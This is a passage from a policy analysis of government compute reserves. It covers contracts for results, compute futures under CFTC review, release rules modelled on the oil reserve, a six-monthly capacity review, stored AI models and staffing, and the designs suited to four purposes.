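Some results are harder to check. An independent engineer can confirm that a reported software flaw is real, but no one knows how many flaws the search missed. Planting flaws in the code and counting how many the search finds gives a rough estimate, if natural flaws are about as hard to find. A volcanic ash forecast is even harder to check, because the town must decide whether to evacuate before the outcome is known. The buyer would have to test the forecasting method on past eruptions and then trust it.

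Contracts for results work best for fixed tasks. For a competitive task, a contract to match "the best attacker" would be hard to price and harder to enforce. The government also can't easily change the work a contract covers. If the next virus requires a kind of simulation the contract leaves out, a stock of general-purpose chips will be more useful than a guarantee of 50 million screenings of a different kind.

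### Compute futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract at 730 GPU-hours, roughly one chip for a month, with a separate contract for each of the next 36 months. CME Group planned to start trading in October 2026. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has since extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading can't begin before early 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese report that relays the Financial Times. In *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026), CME Group's Terrence Duffy complains that the prediction-market company Kalshi already offers a similar product, but the later Taiwanese report lists Kalshi among the companies that have only announced plans.

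The health ministry's job takes 480,000 GPU-hours, or about 658 contracts. If the ministry bought the contracts at $3 an hour and rents then rose to $6, it would receive about $1.4 million, which would cover the whole increase in its rent as long as its provider's price moved with the index.

But the ministry may be unable to buy chips with the cash, because the number of chips is fixed in the short run and customers on long contracts may refuse to sell at any price it can offer. If a job then goes unfinished, $1.4 million would cover less than 1% of the $1 billion loss used in the earlier valuation.

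The futures might not pay out in a shortage. When on-demand H100s sold out in early 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite index fell by two cents, so a ministry holding 658 contracts on such an index would have lost about $10,000. CME Group's contracts use a different index, from Silicon Data, but any index of posted prices can also fail to rise during a shortage.

The CFTC raises related concerns in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), noting that buyers and sellers agree most prices privately and asking whether a large provider could move an index by changing its posted rates. It expects most compute futures to settle in cash at first because physical delivery is difficult. A contract with physical delivery would help an emergency buyer more, but it would have to specify the chip type, region, network and much else. The CFTC compares compute with electricity,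 which buyers also can't stockpile.

Better algorithms also create a mismatch, because the contracts follow the price of a GPU-hour while the ministry cares about the price of a finished job. If efficiency triples within a year, the job takes a third as many hours and 219 contracts are enough, so someone has to notice the surplus and sell it. The CFTC mentions contracts on a set volume of AI tokens as an alternative. These would follow the cost of AI work more closely, though a token from one model can be worth far more than one from another.

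Futures also lose money when rents fall. A ministry that wanted year-round protection would hold 658 contracts for each month, and a $1 fall in rents would cost it about $5.8 million over the year, more than twice the net cost of the 700-chip recall reserve. Futures are better suited to planned work, such as a project for which a university knows it will rent 200 chips next summer.

An operator that rents out its reserve between emergencies might sell futures instead of buying them, to protect its income from falling rents. If it rented out 700 chips for 60% of the time, it would sell 420 contracts a month. If an emergency then raised rents from $3 to $6, it would owe about $920,000 a month while the recalled chips earned nothing. A government could afford this, but the operator should set aside the money beforehand.

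### Release rules and pressure to sell

Each of these designs needs a rule about when to use the capacity. The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve has had one since 1975, when Congress created the reserve after the Arab oil embargo. The president can order a full emergency sale only if he or she finds that energy supply is severely interrupted or that international obligations require a sale. This rule gives one elected official a lot of discretion. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden ordered the sale of 180 million barrels. His administration cited the disruption from the war, while critics said he wanted cheaper petrol before the midterm elections, and both could be true.

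Congress has also used the oil to raise money. The government sold 28 million barrels in 1996 and 1997 for budget reasons, and a 2016 law ordered the sale of another 25 million to help pay for medical research. Governments would be tempted to sell a chip reserve for the same reason. Rising rental prices made idle H100s more expensive to hold in early 2026, so a finance ministry would have had the strongest case for selling them during the shortage, when replacements were hardest to get.

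Compute is easier to manage than oil in one respect, because the government can lend a cluster to flood forecasters for a month and get it back almost unchanged, whereas it can't recover a barrel it has sold. The operator can therefore be fairly generous with short loans, as long as it can end them if a second emergency begins, but sales and long leases need stricter rules.

Three rules could limit the political pressure. An emergency release could end automatically after 30 days unless a body outside the operating agency renewed it. The federal blueprint already assigns activation to a separate body. Income from leases and sales could go into a fund that pays only for replacement chips, not for roads or tax cuts. And the operator could be allowed to sell chips only if tests showed that the reserve no longer needed them, whatever their market price.

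That last condition matters because some sales make sense. Better algorithms can leave a reserve with many times the capacity a fixed job requires. A ban on all sales would make the public pay for chips it no longer needs for protection.

A pace-control reserve would also face pressure from AI companies, since those waiting for chips will lobby for every release.

### A review every six months

To tell a real surplus from a convenient one, the operator has to measure what the reserve can do. It could run the same review every six months:

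1. Keep a fixed set of emergency tasks, each with its data, required quality and deadline. The set might include screening drug compounds, forecasting a past hurricane and finding planted flaws in a program. An outside body holds some of the test items in secret, so that nobody can tune a model to them.
2. Run every task on the reserve with the original software. A slower result than last time points to failing hardware.
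3. Run the tasks again with the best current software, first on the reserve and then on a few of the newest chips, rented for a day. The results give the algorithmic gain and the share of it that the old chips can use.
4. Update the work each emergency requires. This may stay the same for drug screening, but for cyber defence it depends on what attackers now have.
5. Recalculate the coverage ratio, counting only capacity that became available on time in an unannounced test. Then project the ratio to the date when chips ordered today would be ready.

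The operator should expand the reserve if the projected ratio is below 1 and more chips would help. It should replace chips that can't run a necessary model, or that cost more to keep than new ones would. If the ratio is comfortably above 1 but could fall again, the operator can lease out the surplus while keeping the right to recall it. It should sell chips, or let a contract lapse, only after two reviews in a row have found a surplus that is likely to last.

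In the example below, new chips take a year to arrive. Drug-screening algorithms improve 3x a year and hurricane codes 1.1x. In the cyber task, both sides have the same algorithms and the attacker's hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. (All the ratios are invented.)

| Task | January | July | Projected for the following July | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug screening | 1.2 | 2.1 | 6.2 | Lease out the surplus, and release it if the next review agrees |
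| Hurricane forecast | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Keep the chips |
| Search for software flaws | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Expand, with newer chips |
| Analysis with a new secure model | 1.0 | 0, as the model won't load | 0 | Replace some of the chips |

The first two tasks both have ratios above 1 in July, but the reserve couldn't do them at the same time. Drug screening, with a ratio of 2.1, takes up 1/2.1, or 48%, of the capacity until its deadline, and the hurricane forecast takes up another 73%, for a total of 121%. If an epidemic and a hurricane could happen in the same season, the capacity left over from drug screening isn't surplus yet.

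Reviewing the reserve every six months is reasonable if efficiency is improving threefold a year, because the gain between reviews is about 1.7x, large enough to stand out from ordinary variation in test results. At 1.3x a year, the gain would be only 14%, and the operator should wait for two or three reviews before acting on it. If each review occupies the whole reserve for two days, testing uses about 1% of its yearly capacity.

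The fixed tasks will become outdated. In 2031, a reserve could pass every test written in 2026 and still be useless against that year's cyberattacks. The operator should add new tasks as new threats appear, but keep running the old ones because they are the only way to compare one year with another.

### Models, software and staff

If a reserve's operator has to choose, license and approve an AI model after an emergency begins, it may use up most of the time it has to respond. The operator should therefore store at least two approved models in advance, along with the software that runs them. The models should come from different developers in case one gets into a dispute with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The licences should cover emergency use by outsiders, such as university virologists. The operator can replace the stored models with new versions after each review,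 but should keep the last version that worked.

Data and user accounts need the same treatment. The National Science and Technology Council wants data-sharing rules in place before a crisis and real data sets available for training exercises. It also says users should later publish the data and code from their projects. That seems a good default for drug research, but users who search for flaws in the power grid would have to wait to publish until engineers had repaired them.

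Stockpiled equipment can become unusable without maintenance. In spring 2020, about 2,000 ventilators in the Strategic National Stockpile were unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed. Servers and the pumps that cool them also need maintenance contracts.

The air fleet requires airlines to keep four flight-deck crews for every aircraft they commit. A computing centre would also need about four people for each post staffed around the clock, since a week has 168 hours and one person works perhaps 40. Few agencies could keep such a team waiting for an emergency. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, proposes a part-time Tech Force Reserve, which would let the government call on people who otherwise work in industry. Many would probably work for the cloud providers and AI companies that are busiest in the same crisis, so the government should check how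 many could leave their jobs.

### Designs for the four purposes

A reserve will usually need more than one of these designs, because it needs a building, chips and staff to operate. The table leaves out futures, which can make a budget more predictable but can't supply computing capacity.

| Purpose | Main design | Useful additions | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra capacity in a civil emergency | Recall rights over a share of machines in daily use | Contracts for results on fixed jobs; options from several providers | Users or providers release the machines too late |
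| Defence and intelligence | Staggered replacement at secure sites | Spare power and cooling; priority orders; commercial chips for unclassified work | The budget grows more slowly than rivals' capacity |
| Control of the pace of AI development | Stored chips on leases that the operator can end | Release limits in effective compute; an independent body to approve releases | Algorithms improve on chips outside the reserve, or companies win early releases |
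| Safety research | A fixed share of an AI company's growing compute | Older chips for repeated experiments on fixed models | The company cuts the share when it wants the chips for its products |
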